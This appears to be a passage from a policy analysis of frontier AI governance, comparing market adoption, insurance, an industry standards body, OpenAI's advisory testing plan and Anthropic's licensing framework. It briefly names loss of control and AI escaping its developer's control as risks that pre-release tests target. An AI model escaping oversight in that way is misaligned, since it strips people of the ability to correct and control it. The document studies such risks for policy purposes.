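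These standards include SOC 2 and ISO 27001, which cover information security, and ISO/IEC 42001, a certifiable standard for how an organisation manages AI. Business customers commonly ask for such certificates, which is reasonable evidence that buyers can spread a practice without a law. But buyers mostly ask about harm to themselves. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which about 60% of business leaders had slowed their use of AI because they were worried about errors and malfunctions. A company buying customer-service software has much less reason to ask whether the model could help a stranger make a virus.

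Three providers supply the underlying model for over 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. If those three adopted a stricter test, that test would cover most business use at once. But a customer who thinks their tests are too weak has few alternatives. Customers also have no leverage over some developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, which doesn't prioritise selling to businesses or even releasing models.

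Governments are also large customers, and could refuse to buy from developers that lack a safety certificate. The US government already does something like this for cloud computing with FedRAMP, a security approval that some of the agents in the index have. But a government can also use its buying power to press a developer to loosen its rules. The Future of Life Institute's index records that Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract after refusing to allow unrestricted use of its model, though that dispute was about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance rather than testing before release.

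### Insurers and Underwriters Laboratories

Insurance gives someone other than the developer a financial reason to care about safety. An insurer that has to pay for accidents can charge careful customers less, require particular safeguards, or refuse coverage.

The best-known precedent is Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which insurers founded in 1894 to manage the new hazards of electricity. UL wrote safety standards, tested products against them and listed the ones that passed. Manufacturers could later put UL's label on those products. An insurer could charge more for a building with unlisted equipment, or decline to cover it, so a manufacturer without UL's approval risked losing customers even where no law required that approval.

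This worked partly because insurers paid for the fires, so a lax test would have cost them money. Fires were also common enough for insurers to learn which products caused them, and a cable that passed a test was still the same cable months later. But the arrangement didn't stay purely private, because many cities wrote the insurers' electrical code into their own rules.

Insurers haven't yet taken on this role for frontier AI. Most of the risk from AI agents falls under what Trout and colleagues call silent coverage, which means older cyber and liability policies that don't mention AI and for which insurers don't charge extra to cover it. Developers and customers with these policies don't pay higher premiums for being careless. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI losses, while others offer policies specifically for AI. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance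 market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses in another survey reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

Trout and colleagues want insurers to build something like UL for AI agents, with detailed standards and accredited auditors. They accept that past claims are a poor guide when the length of task an agent can complete doubles roughly every four months. Insurers would instead base prices on safety and performance tests. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would gain from such a market, though the report also has contributors from established insurers, universities and AI developers.

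*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes a more modest version of the argument. It concedes that insurers may be unable to tell a safer frontier developer from a more dangerous one. They could still require basic precautions, as cyber insurers do when they require customers to log in with more than a password. A crude premium would also make developers pay in advance for some of the harm they might cause. It wouldn't reward a developer for testing more carefully, but it might lead the developer to do less of whatever is risky.

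The main weakness is that insurance works best for losses that an insurer can afford to pay. Trout and colleagues don't expect ordinary policies to cover the societal-scale harms in developers' safety frameworks, such as biological weapons or loss of control over AI. They propose other arrangements for these, including government backstops and a mutual (an insurer owned by the developers it covers). A mutual is promising because each developer would help pay for its rivals' accidents and so have a reason to check their tests. For now, though, Trout and colleagues also advise insurers to exclude losses caused by failures at the companies that supply the underlying models. The policies would then put much less pressure on the developers of frontier models than on the businesses that use them.

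### Investors, staff and the Frontier Model Forum

There is less evidence for the remaining channels. Investors should want to avoid an accident or a government order that halts sales. But Ball points out that developers recover a significant part of a frontier model's cost in the few months after release, which makes each week of extra testing expensive, so an investor could reasonably press for more caution or less. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, it is uncertain how much demand for audits investors, insurers and business customers would create where governments don't.

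Staff carry knowledge between companies. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and in 2024 Jan Leike, who had co-led a safety team at OpenAI, moved to Anthropic. Such moves may help explain why the early frameworks are so alike. But METR's proposal was public, so companies could have copied it without hiring anyone.

Developers also share practices through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its brief on the components of a safety framework gives newcomers a template but puts no pressure on companies that ignore it.

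### What developers know, and how fast they can act on it

The argument that developers know more about their models than regulators do is stronger than the evidence for most of these channels. Developers see a model while it is still in training, run more tests on it than anyone else, and learn after release how people try to misuse it. Ball argues that safety has to be learned through this kind of experience. Anthropic, for instance, could use the public's reactions to Fable 5 to work out which of its biology blocks were unnecessary. A government office that sees the model only before release wouldn't have that information.

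Developers can also revise their rules quickly. Anthropic had published eight versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy by May 2026, four of them since February, according to METR's *Published company policies*. The average standard at the Internet Engineering Task Force took more than two years.

A failed California bill, SB 1047, shows how quickly a legal rule can become outdated. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, assuming that more training meant more dangerous abilities. In September 2024, the month the governor vetoed it, OpenAI released o1 and o1-mini, models that improved their answers by spending longer on each question. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) write that the bill would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini, although it beat many frontier models at coding. They prefer rules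 that apply to a company once it spends enough on AI research or computing, whatever kind of model it builds.

This evidence counts against fixed technical definitions in statutes. It is weaker evidence against a regulator that can update its own rules, though Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that the government has enough technical staff to update them well. Developers are experts on what their models can do, but they have no special authority to decide how much risk other people should bear.

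### Ball's alternative to improvised licensing

Ball wrote the June essay after the US government had stopped public access to Anthropic's Fable and had reportedly asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of US companies. An executive order that month had described the government's testing programme as voluntary, but Ball argued that it had become a licensing system in practice, with no published requirements. Neither the companies nor the officials knew what a developer had to do to get approval, so the officials would keep refusing.

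The refusals didn't last as long as this suggested, since Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the general public in September. But Ball's other objections don't depend on how long they lasted. Companies are building data centres on the assumption that they can sell AI to the whole world, and restricting the best models to a few customers undermines that plan. Restricting them also leaves the most powerful technology with organisations that are already powerful, including the government.

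Ball would instead start from the developers' own frameworks. Congress would turn the state laws that make large developers publish these frameworks into national law. Private auditors would then check whether each company follows its framework and how it controls the use of AI to build better AI. A federal agency or council would approve the auditors, and different auditors could specialise in cybersecurity, biology or the automation of AI research.

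Ball argues for using private auditors because they could pay far more than the civil service, obtain computing power quickly, and invent new methods, such as continuous audits done partly by AI. Foreign governments might also trust them more than a US agency. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) shows that something similar can be done voluntarily. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that developers use internally.

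The government could make the auditors' certificate compulsory, offer certified companies some protection from lawsuits, or buy only from them. Ball predicts that even a voluntary certificate would matter, because large companies would avoid uncertified developers and insurers would be reluctant to cover them. This is plausible given how security certificates spread, but nobody has tested it with a frontier safety certificate.

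Ball's proposal therefore mixes market adoption with law. Developers would write the rules, but a statute would require them to publish those rules, and the government would decide who could audit the developers. If a company needed the certificate to operate, the certificate would in effect be a licence for the company rather than for each model. Ball's strongest points are about licensing without known requirements, and they have less force against a licence with published tests and enough qualified staff to run them.

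### Whether rigour spreads with the document

Supporters of market adoption can argue that nobody yet knows how to write an excellent safety standard, and that developers are best placed to try. Critics can object that companies will copy each other's safety documents without the rigour behind them. Ball accepts that auditors would at first only check companies against rules the companies had written themselves. But after a few years inside several companies, auditors would have seen which practices work and could help write a common standard.

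Some evidence supports this hope. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind took precautions over biological weapons in 2025, before California's law took effect. All three accepted restrictions without being certain they were needed, so actual safety practices, and not just paperwork, had spread among the leading companies.

The evidence is worse for the industry as a whole. A company that adopted the best practices of all its peers would score 51% on the scale used in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling 2025), almost three times the median, so most companies haven't copied good practices that already exist. Companies also may not follow the practices they put on paper. Eleven of the twelve frameworks include security for model weights, but a study cited by Bengio and colleagues found that companies had done least to keep their earlier voluntary promises in this area.

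Frameworks can also get weaker after publication. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed one. Some of these changes may have been sensible, since dropping an outdated test counts as a removal. Zhu relied on an AI model for the first round of coding, and no second person coded the changes independently. But the Future of Life Institute's index found a similar retreat by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally, in some cases citing what competitors might do.

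Zhu's most troubling result for market adoption is that companies failed to identify 64% of the significant changes in their own accounts of their revisions, including 70% of the weakenings and 52% of the strengthenings. Customers and insurers can't penalise a company for dropping a safeguard if they don't know it has done so. Anthropic has published marked-up comparisons of every revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy since version 2.2, so anyone willing to read them can see the changes. Zhu wants the law to require every developer to list its changes one by one, because the duties in California and the EU don't go that far.

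## The case for a standards body, or for required testing without a veto

Under market adoption, developers decide how much outsiders learn about their safety practices. Two proposals from 2026 would change that without giving a government office the final say over each release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wants an industry-funded body to test frontier models, at first only those that developers volunteer. OpenAI wants to require government testing of the most capable models, but the government would only give advice. Both proposals come from companies the new rules would cover.

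### Hassabis's industry-funded body

Hassabis published the plan on 14 July 2026. It is based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates US stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency. AI companies would provide most of the funding. Hassabis wrote that the body would need a lot of money to attract top technical staff and pay for large-scale testing, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

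Independent experts, such as Turing Award winners, would hold a majority on the board, and the other seats would go to industry, government and open-source developers, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. Developers would fund the body but could not outvote the other members, though their influence would depend partly on who chose the independent experts.

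The body would set the benchmarks for which models count as frontier, updating them as models improve, and test those models for deception and for dangerous cyber and biological abilities. The rules would apply to open and closed models from any country. Hassabis also wanted the body to be able to coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew, which no developer can do alone.

In the first stage, developers would share their models voluntarily. Axios describes a review of up to 30 days before release, which would limit the delay for developers. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, describes one of at least 30 days, which would guarantee testers a minimum. Either would be close to what some outside testers already get. SecureBio, for example, had access to GPT-6.2 Astra for 22 days before its release. But when a company releases models three months apart, as Anthropic has, a 30-day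 review could take up a third of the time between releases unless it overlapped with the company's own tests.

In the second stage, once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. This would in effect be a deployment licence, with a private body doing the testing. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, wants a government agency with the power to block unsafe models, so at this stage the two proposals would differ mainly in who holds that power.

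The best argument for starting with a voluntary stage is that nobody yet knows which tests should decide whether a model is released. A voluntary stage would let testers discover that a test was too easy, or that a threshold was set wrongly, before a company's revenue depended on the result.

The plan also attracted people who dislike regulation. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI czar, has generally opposed anything resembling licensing, but preferred the plan to direct government regulation of frontier AI. Microsoft's chief executive endorsed it, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called it thoughtful.

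### How FINRA works and what its critics say

FINRA writes rules for brokers, sets qualifying exams, inspects firms, and can fine, suspend or expel them. Its members pay for most of this through fees. The SEC reviews its rules and can overturn its penalties. Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join, so a firm can't escape the rules by leaving and continue that business.

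Congress made membership compulsory for brokers, but Hassabis's first stage would have no equivalent requirement. Congress would probably have to pass a law before an AI body could keep a model off the market. The body would also need a government agency to oversee it. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a broker through a fast-track procedure before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A private AI tester that blocked a release could expect a similar challenge.

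FINRA mostly approves firms and people and then supervises them, and it doesn't test every investment before a broker sells it. Its record is therefore some evidence of whether an industry-funded body would be tough on its members, but little evidence of whether one could run good tests on AI models.

Kahn collects several complaints about FINRA. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the brokerages that fund it over the investors it should protect. Whistleblowers have said that it does little about problem brokers at major firms. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, said that its fines are too low and that some larger brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply.

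FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted" as a warning to investors, but didn't apply the label to any firm in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting reviewed public records of complaints, regulatory events and ties to expelled firms, and found at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label. SLCG advises law firms that bring securities cases, so it has a commercial interest in finding misconduct. Bennett's complaint is harder to dismiss, because he had run the department that sought the fines.

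These complaints don't prove that industry funding caused the leniency, since government regulators can be lenient too. But an AI body would be more exposed to pressure from its funders than FINRA, which has more than 3,000 member firms. If three developers shared the cost of an AI body equally, each would provide a third of its budget, and any of them could withdraw during the voluntary stage. A compulsory levy would remove most of that leverage.

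### OpenAI's blueprint: compulsory testing, optional advice

OpenAI had published its own plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), six weeks earlier, on 2 June. The plan starts from the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. Under the plan, Congress would write the requirements these laws share into national law, including published safety frameworks, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Congress would also require yearly independent audits and override state laws on the same risks.

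The blueprint gives the main role in testing to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department unit that evaluates frontier models. Congress would first make CAISI permanent and give it money, classified computing facilities and the freedom to hire quickly at competitive pay. Once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, the process would work like this:

1. The developer of one of the most capable models submits it to CAISI before public release.
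2. CAISI evaluates what the model can do, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains.
3. CAISI recommends changes, but can't approve or block the release.
4. The developer decides what to do, and publishes the findings and its response to them.

The law would set a deadline for the evaluation. If CAISI missed it for any reason, including a lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. New versions of the model would need another evaluation only if they crossed set thresholds.

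The two plans compare as follows:

| Plan | Must the developer submit the model? | Who decides on release? | What if the testers run late? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, first stage | No | The developer | The developer can release |
| Hassabis, second stage | Yes | The standards body, because the model must pass | The model waits, unless the rules set a deadline |
| OpenAI | Yes, if it is among the most capable | The developer | The developer can release without penalty |

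OpenAI argues that a strong system needs several sources of expertise rather than "a single institutional gatekeeper". It also wants to protect iterative deployment, releasing models in steps and learning from how people use them. If CAISI wrongly judged a model dangerous, the developer could explain why it disagreed and release the model anyway, whereas under a licence the same mistake would keep a useful model off the market.

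The blueprint also covers some risks that arise before a model is released, which a test just before release could miss. Organisations certified by CAISI would periodically assess how the developers of the most capable models use powerful models internally, how well they protect those models, and how far AI has begun to speed up its own development.

OpenAI writes that no single company should decide the pace of AI development, yet its plan would let each company decide on its own releases. Its answer is that CAISI's findings would inform elected officials, who could then make stricter rules. But Congress is unlikely to pass a law in the weeks between a worrying evaluation and a release.

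The deadline is the weakest part. It would keep a slow office from delaying harmless models indefinitely, but it would also let a government make the evaluations useless by underfunding CAISI, and let a developer benefit from being slow to give the evaluators access. The law could fix the second problem by having the deadline period begin only when CAISI had everything it needed.

CAISI's recent history makes missed deadlines a realistic worry. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after about three months. Kahn reports that the administration had already replaced its original choice for the job because he had once worked for Anthropic. OpenAI's plan depends on making CAISI much stronger, so it puts the money and staff first.

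### Gadinis's case for independent standards and audits

The law professor Stavros Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, doubts that any federal regulator could stay independent. He argues that since the Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House. A president could then fire the head of an AI regulator, or an official supervising an AI version of FINRA, at will.

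Gadinis thinks companies have already built much of what good governance needs. At Microsoft, for example, an internal office has reviewed more than 1,900 sensitive uses of AI since 2019, and once refused to put real-time facial recognition on police body cameras. But no independent person checks that such reviews happen. Gadinis wants a written standard that frontier developers must meet, and auditors to verify that they do.

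The model for a standards body is international accounting. In 1973 professional accounting bodies set up a committee in London to write standards, and for a quarter of a century it operated as a club. The SEC then refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. From 2001 the members of its standard-setting board worked full-time, gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a foundation they didn't control. In 2009 a group of securities regulators gained a veto over who could sit on the board, but no other power. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards.

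This separates the people who fund the rules from the people who write them, which is a good answer to the complaint that industry funding must produce rules that suit the industry. It is less convincing as a way to avoid relying on government. The accountants reformed their organization because they wanted something from the SEC, and public companies need auditors because the law requires them to file audited accounts. An AI standards board would need a similar source of pressure, and in the United States the obvious sources are the agencies that Gadinis distrusts. Foreign governments, insurers or large customers could provide some of it instead.

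Speed is another problem. Accountants took 28 years to go from a club to an independent board, even with centuries of bookkeeping to draw on. An auditor can check that a developer ran the biology test it promised, but needs a different kind of expertise to judge whether the test was hard enough. Audits could therefore begin well before anyone had agreed on what the standard should require.

### The stalled order and the companies' own body

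For a few weeks in the summer, the US government seemed likely to create a standards body like Hassabis's. Bloomberg reported in July that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for one under SEC supervision, and that the White House chief of staff was reviewing it. Researchers at the Council on Foreign Relations and the Brookings Institution were already writing about how to design it, in the Council's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

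The administration circulated a draft executive order calling for a self-regulatory organisation for companies that make state-of-the-art models. The order stalled in August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft hadn't won enough support inside the administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), another account of the same reporting, attributes the delay to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

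The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies were discussing such a body before 12 September, when Amodei publicly called for AI companies to coordinate on testing and audits. By late September they planned to launch one without government oversight by the end of the year or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Its provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

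The Authority would set standards for testing before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. It would also work out how companies should carry out the voluntary safety promises they have already made. The planners hadn't decided what enforcement powers it would have or whether it would test models itself. Some thought CAISI lacked the resources to do all the testing that frontier models need, and wanted the Authority to supplement CAISI's testing.

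The companies based their plan on FINRA, which gets its authority from a law that makes firms join and an agency that reviews its rules. Without government oversight, the new body would have neither, and would be closer to the accountants' club before 2001. The planners considered several people from outside the three companies for senior roles, including the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and METR's founder, Beth Barnes, though they hadn't yet approached everyone on the list. One possible scientific adviser, Paul Christiano, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. A standard-setter would have to give up a tie like that under the rules that accountants adopted in 2001.

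On 29 September the White House announced an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with industry. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. This approach sounds much closer to Hassabis's voluntary stage than to his compulsory one.

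The question of independence came up again in November. By then the Commerce Department had a Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently CAISI under a new name. Its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The request supports Gadinis's worry about federal regulators. It is also a problem for OpenAI's plan, because a developer could more easily dismiss an evaluation that looked political.

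### Can a body that developers can bypass still coordinate them?

In Farrell and Saloner's model, a hybrid system in which firms negotiate but can also act alone did better than a committee whose members could only negotiate. This result may not apply to a voluntary AI body. In the model, a firm that acts alone sets the standard, because its rival gains by adopting the same design. A developer that skips a safety review may instead give its rivals a reason to skip it too.

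A simple game shows when this matters. Two developers each decide whether to submit a model for review or skip the review and release early. Skipping brings in extra sales, especially if the rival waits, but costs the developer an amount F in lost customers, higher insurance or damaged reputation. These are illustrative payoffs to one developer:

| | Rival submits | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| Developer submits | 4 | 0 |
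| Developer skips | 5 − F | 2 − F |

If F is below 1, each developer does better by skipping, whatever its rival does, so both skip. Each then gets 2 − F, but would have got 4 if both had submitted. If F is above 2, each does better by submitting, whatever its rival does. If F is between 1 and 2, each does best by doing what the other does.

A body with no power to punish can be most useful in that middle range. If it gives each developer good reason to expect that the other will submit, both will. It can do this by getting public commitments from its members and announcing who has kept them. Below 1, promises aren't enough, and something has to make skipping less attractive.

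OpenAI's blueprint would put more pressure on developers by making them publish what CAISI found and what they did about it. It would also bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that hadn't had a recognised safety evaluation. But the rule would require only that the evaluation took place, so an agency could still buy a system that had done badly. Hassabis also suggested a reward, predicting that companies would value the prestige of having a model important enough to test.

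F will differ between developers. A company that sells to banks and hospitals has more to lose from a bad report than one that gives its models away or sells mainly outside the United States. The planned Authority doesn't expect to evaluate Meta or many open-source developers in its first round, though it could include them later if their models became capable enough. Starting with fewer companies could make agreement faster, since three have less to negotiate than a dozen, but it also leaves rivals free to release models without review while the members wait.

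The excluded companies worry instead about who sets the rules. In September, Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails, but objected to a few companies deciding what they should be. The risk is real because the Authority would help decide which models count as frontier, and its founders could write requirements that only large companies can afford. An independent board majority, as in Hassabis's plan, would reduce that risk if its members had no stake in the founders.

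A voluntary body would probably agree on reporting and auditing first, and might never agree on thresholds that stop a release. Developers all benefit from a common format for incident reports, or from an auditor's certificate that is valid in several countries, and a company that departs from these mostly inconveniences itself. But a strict threshold that delays a profitable model gives its developer a strong reason to leave the agreement.

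### If the review is voluntary, is it only advice?

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, understood the practical reasons for Hassabis's voluntary stage. But he said there must be "a clear and precise roadmap" to a compulsory system, and called for independent audits of whether companies meet the standards. Without the compulsory stage, a developer could ignore important advice from the testers and follow only what was easy to adopt. OpenAI's version makes testing compulsory but still lets the developer reject every recommendation.

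Supporters can reply that advice already changes releases, as SecureBio's findings did with GPT-6.2 Astra. Publishing the advice can add legal pressure, because a developer that released a model despite a public warning would struggle to defend itself in court if the predicted harm followed. OpenAI's blueprint would preserve that pressure because it opposes blanket protection from liability.

This reply works best for problems that a developer can fix in a few days, like the one SecureBio found. It is much less clear that a company would follow advice to hold back its best model for six months while a rival released one. Lawsuits are also a poor substitute for a veto if the harm is a pandemic, because no company could pay for the damage.

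The tests might also never move from advisory to compulsory. Hassabis would make them compulsory once they prove effective, and OpenAI would do so once CAISI has enough capacity. Someone has to decide when these conditions are met, and developers who prefer the voluntary stage could keep arguing that the tests aren't ready. Congress could prevent this by setting a date on which passing becomes compulsory unless it votes for a delay. A fixed date might also lead to better tests, because developers would know that they would soon have to live with the result. In Farrell and Simcoe's model, the prospect of a decision improves proposals in a similar way.

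## The case for licensing

If a model had to pass a test before release, its developer could no longer weigh a worrying result against the sales it would lose by waiting. Supporters of licensing think this is worth the delays and mistakes that a permit system brings. Economists studied the same tradeoff long before frontier AI, first for buyers who can't judge the quality of what they are buying, and then for companies that couldn't pay for the harm they might do.

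### Buyers who can't see quality

Buyers who can't tell good products from bad will pay only for average quality. Sellers of better products then leave, so average quality falls, and the price falls with it. George Akerlof described this spiral in 1970, using used cars as his example. In *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979), Leland showed that the problem is general and asked whether a minimum quality standard would help. A standard does help in some markets, but it can also remove cheap products that some buyers would have been happy with.

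The blog Healthcare Economist summarises the conditions under which a standard is most likely to help. Frontier AI meets them only in part:

- **Buyers care a lot about quality.** Businesses do, but mainly about the failures that would hurt them.
- **Demand doesn't fall much when prices rise.** This is hard to judge. A company that has built AI into its work can't easily give it up, but it may be able to switch to a cheaper model.
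- **Better quality costs little to provide.** Testing is cheap per customer because many customers share one model, but delaying a release is expensive.

Buyers' inability to judge quality isn't enough to justify a licence. Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, agreed with Leland that the problem is general but found that a minimum standard may or may not be desirable. *Regulation of Charlatans in High Skill Professions* finds that a new minimum standard lowers overall welfare in a profession because it reduces the supply of skill. According to Healthcare Economist, Leland also accepted that certification would probably do better than licensing. Certification tells buyers which sellers meet the standard but lets the others keep selling.

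The case for licensing frontier AI depends mainly on harm to people who never bought the product. Certification might be enough if customers were the main victims of a dangerous model. But even a fully informed customer could buy a cheap and capable model that is also useful to terrorists, because other people would bear the harm.

### Companies that couldn't pay for the harm

Lawsuits are one way to make companies care about harm to strangers. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identifies four factors that determine whether lawsuits or safety rules work better.

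| Factor | Why it matters | What it favours for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | Lawsuits leave decisions about safety to the company | Lawsuits, because developers know more about their models |
| Ability to pay | A company has little reason to prevent harm it could never pay for | Rules, for catastrophes |
| Chance of being sued | A company can ignore harm that nobody traces to it | Rules, if victims can't show that a model helped |
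| Administrative cost | Lawsuits cost money only after harm, but a regulator must check everyone | Lawsuits, though there are few developers to check |

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, put most of this into mathematics. A company spends x on precautions, and the probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. If an accident would cause harm h, the best level of spending for society is the one that minimises:

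x + p(x) × h

A company that worries only about lawsuits minimises something smaller:

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

Here q is the probability that victims sue, and y is the most the company can pay. The company ignores any harm above y and counts only a fraction q of the rest, so it spends too little on safety. A regulator can require more spending, but in the model it can't see how much harm each company might do, so it sets one standard for everyone. That standard is too strict for the safer companies and too lax for the more dangerous ones.

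Suppose, for illustration, that p(x) is 1/(1 + x), with x in millions of dollars, and that an accident would cost $10 billion at developer A and $1 trillion at developer B. The last column adds both developers' spending to the expected harm from their accidents.

| Arrangement | A spends | B spends | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal spending | $99m | $999m | $2.2bn |
| The same rule for both | $710m | $710m | $2.8bn |
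| Victims always sue, and each developer can pay $500bn | $99m | $706m | $2.3bn |
| Victims always sue, and each developer can pay $100bn | $99m | $315m | $3.7bn |
| Victims sue a quarter of the time, and each developer can pay $100bn | $49m | $157m | $6.7bn |

The rule wastes money at A and requires too little of B, but it still works better than lawsuits when developers can pay for only a small part of the harm. If victims always sue, lawsuits work better once each developer can pay about $210 billion.

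Shavell notes that even a large firm can cause harm that is great relative to its assets. The leading AI developers are valuable, but much of their value comes from expected future sales, and a catastrophe could destroy that value just as victims began to sue. Victims might also struggle to prove that a model had made a difference, since someone who released a virus would have little reason to reveal which AI system helped. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes draft legislation that would make it easier to sue AI developers. That would raise the probability of a suit (q) but leave the developers' assets (y) unchanged.

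This supports rules, but not necessarily licensing. A government could set the same safety standard and fine any developer that released a model without meeting it. But if the harm is more than the company can pay for, a fine has the same weakness as a lawsuit.

Checking a model before release matters most when nobody can undo the release. If a developer publishes the model's weights, people can keep their copies whatever a regulator later decides. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can switch it off, although an attacker may already have what they needed.

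### From the 2023 proposals to Amodei's

In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, but neither proposal became law.

Anderljung and colleagues made the fullest case for considering licensing that year. Their contributors included staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not all of them necessarily agreed with every claim. The paper argued that self-regulation was unlikely to be enough, but it presented licensing as only one option. Another was a supervisory authority that could identify and punish companies that broke the rules. The paper also acknowledged that its definition of a frontier model wasn't precise enough for a law.

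Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took longer to support a power to block models. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he explains that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the risks would take or how to test for them. A law written then could have created pointless work and missed the real dangers. Anthropic had seen this problem with its own Responsible Scaling Policy. Amodei writes that if a company commits to a rigid list of requirements, the ones that matter little can easily take up 95% of its compliance effort.

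Amodei therefore had mixed feelings about SB 1047, the failed California bill, and Anthropic supported disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois instead. Disclosure was meant to produce the evidence needed to design more targeted rules later.

Disclosure is limited because the company chooses what to say. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, quotes a California report that draws the lesson from tobacco that companies can distort what the public believes even when evidence is available, so someone independent has to verify their claims.

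Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the main reason Amodei changed his position. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of Anthropic's proposals, reports that the model discovered thousands of severe software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. Amodei concluded that AI models had become strategically important and that serious biological risks might soon follow, with risks from AI autonomy shortly after.

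Mythos is good evidence that the danger is real, but weaker evidence on whether regulators can test for it. Evaluators can measure hacking ability by asking a model to find flaws in software. Testing whether a model would escape its developer's control is much harder, so Amodei's old worry about badly aimed rules still applies to part of the new proposal.

### What Anthropic's text would do

In an essay, Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft, which must pass safety tests before they can carry passengers. Anthropic (2026) published a legislative framework alongside the essay, setting out how a power to block deployment might work. Eight days earlier, OpenAI had published a blueprint for compulsory testing that included no such power.

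The framework would cover a developer that trains models with more than 10^25 computing operations and also either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. It focuses on four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The process would go like this:

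1. The developer tests its models for the four risks and publishes a summary of the results. It also publishes an overall risk report at least every six months.
2. An independent evaluator gets access to the unredacted report and the developer's most capable models. The evaluator then publishes a review, including any disagreement about the level of risk.
3. A government agency checks for violations. These include missing documents, an unqualified or biased evaluator, and an evaluation with too little time or access. It also counts as a violation if the developer or evaluator finds that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards.
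4. The agency can seek a fine or stop the developer from releasing further models until it fixes the problem. In extreme cases it can restrict a model that is already in use.

The evaluators could be private organisations, which the government might license. A government agency could later work alongside them or replace them.

Anthropic also suggests several protections against favouritism. Legislators could require the agency to persuade a court before imposing a penalty, and to act only on the listed violations, not on its own assessment of the risk. They could also require it to hold models with equivalent capabilities to the same standards, and let developers challenge its decisions through a fast judicial review. Legislators could choose among these protections, or start with a weaker enforcement power and strengthen it later.

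This framework isn't quite a deployment licence, because the developer can release a model without the agency's permission. The evaluator also reviews a risk report that may come only every six months, so a developer with a three-month release cycle could launch a model between reviews. Legislators could turn the framework into a licence by barring each model's release until the evaluator had reviewed it and the agency had approved it.

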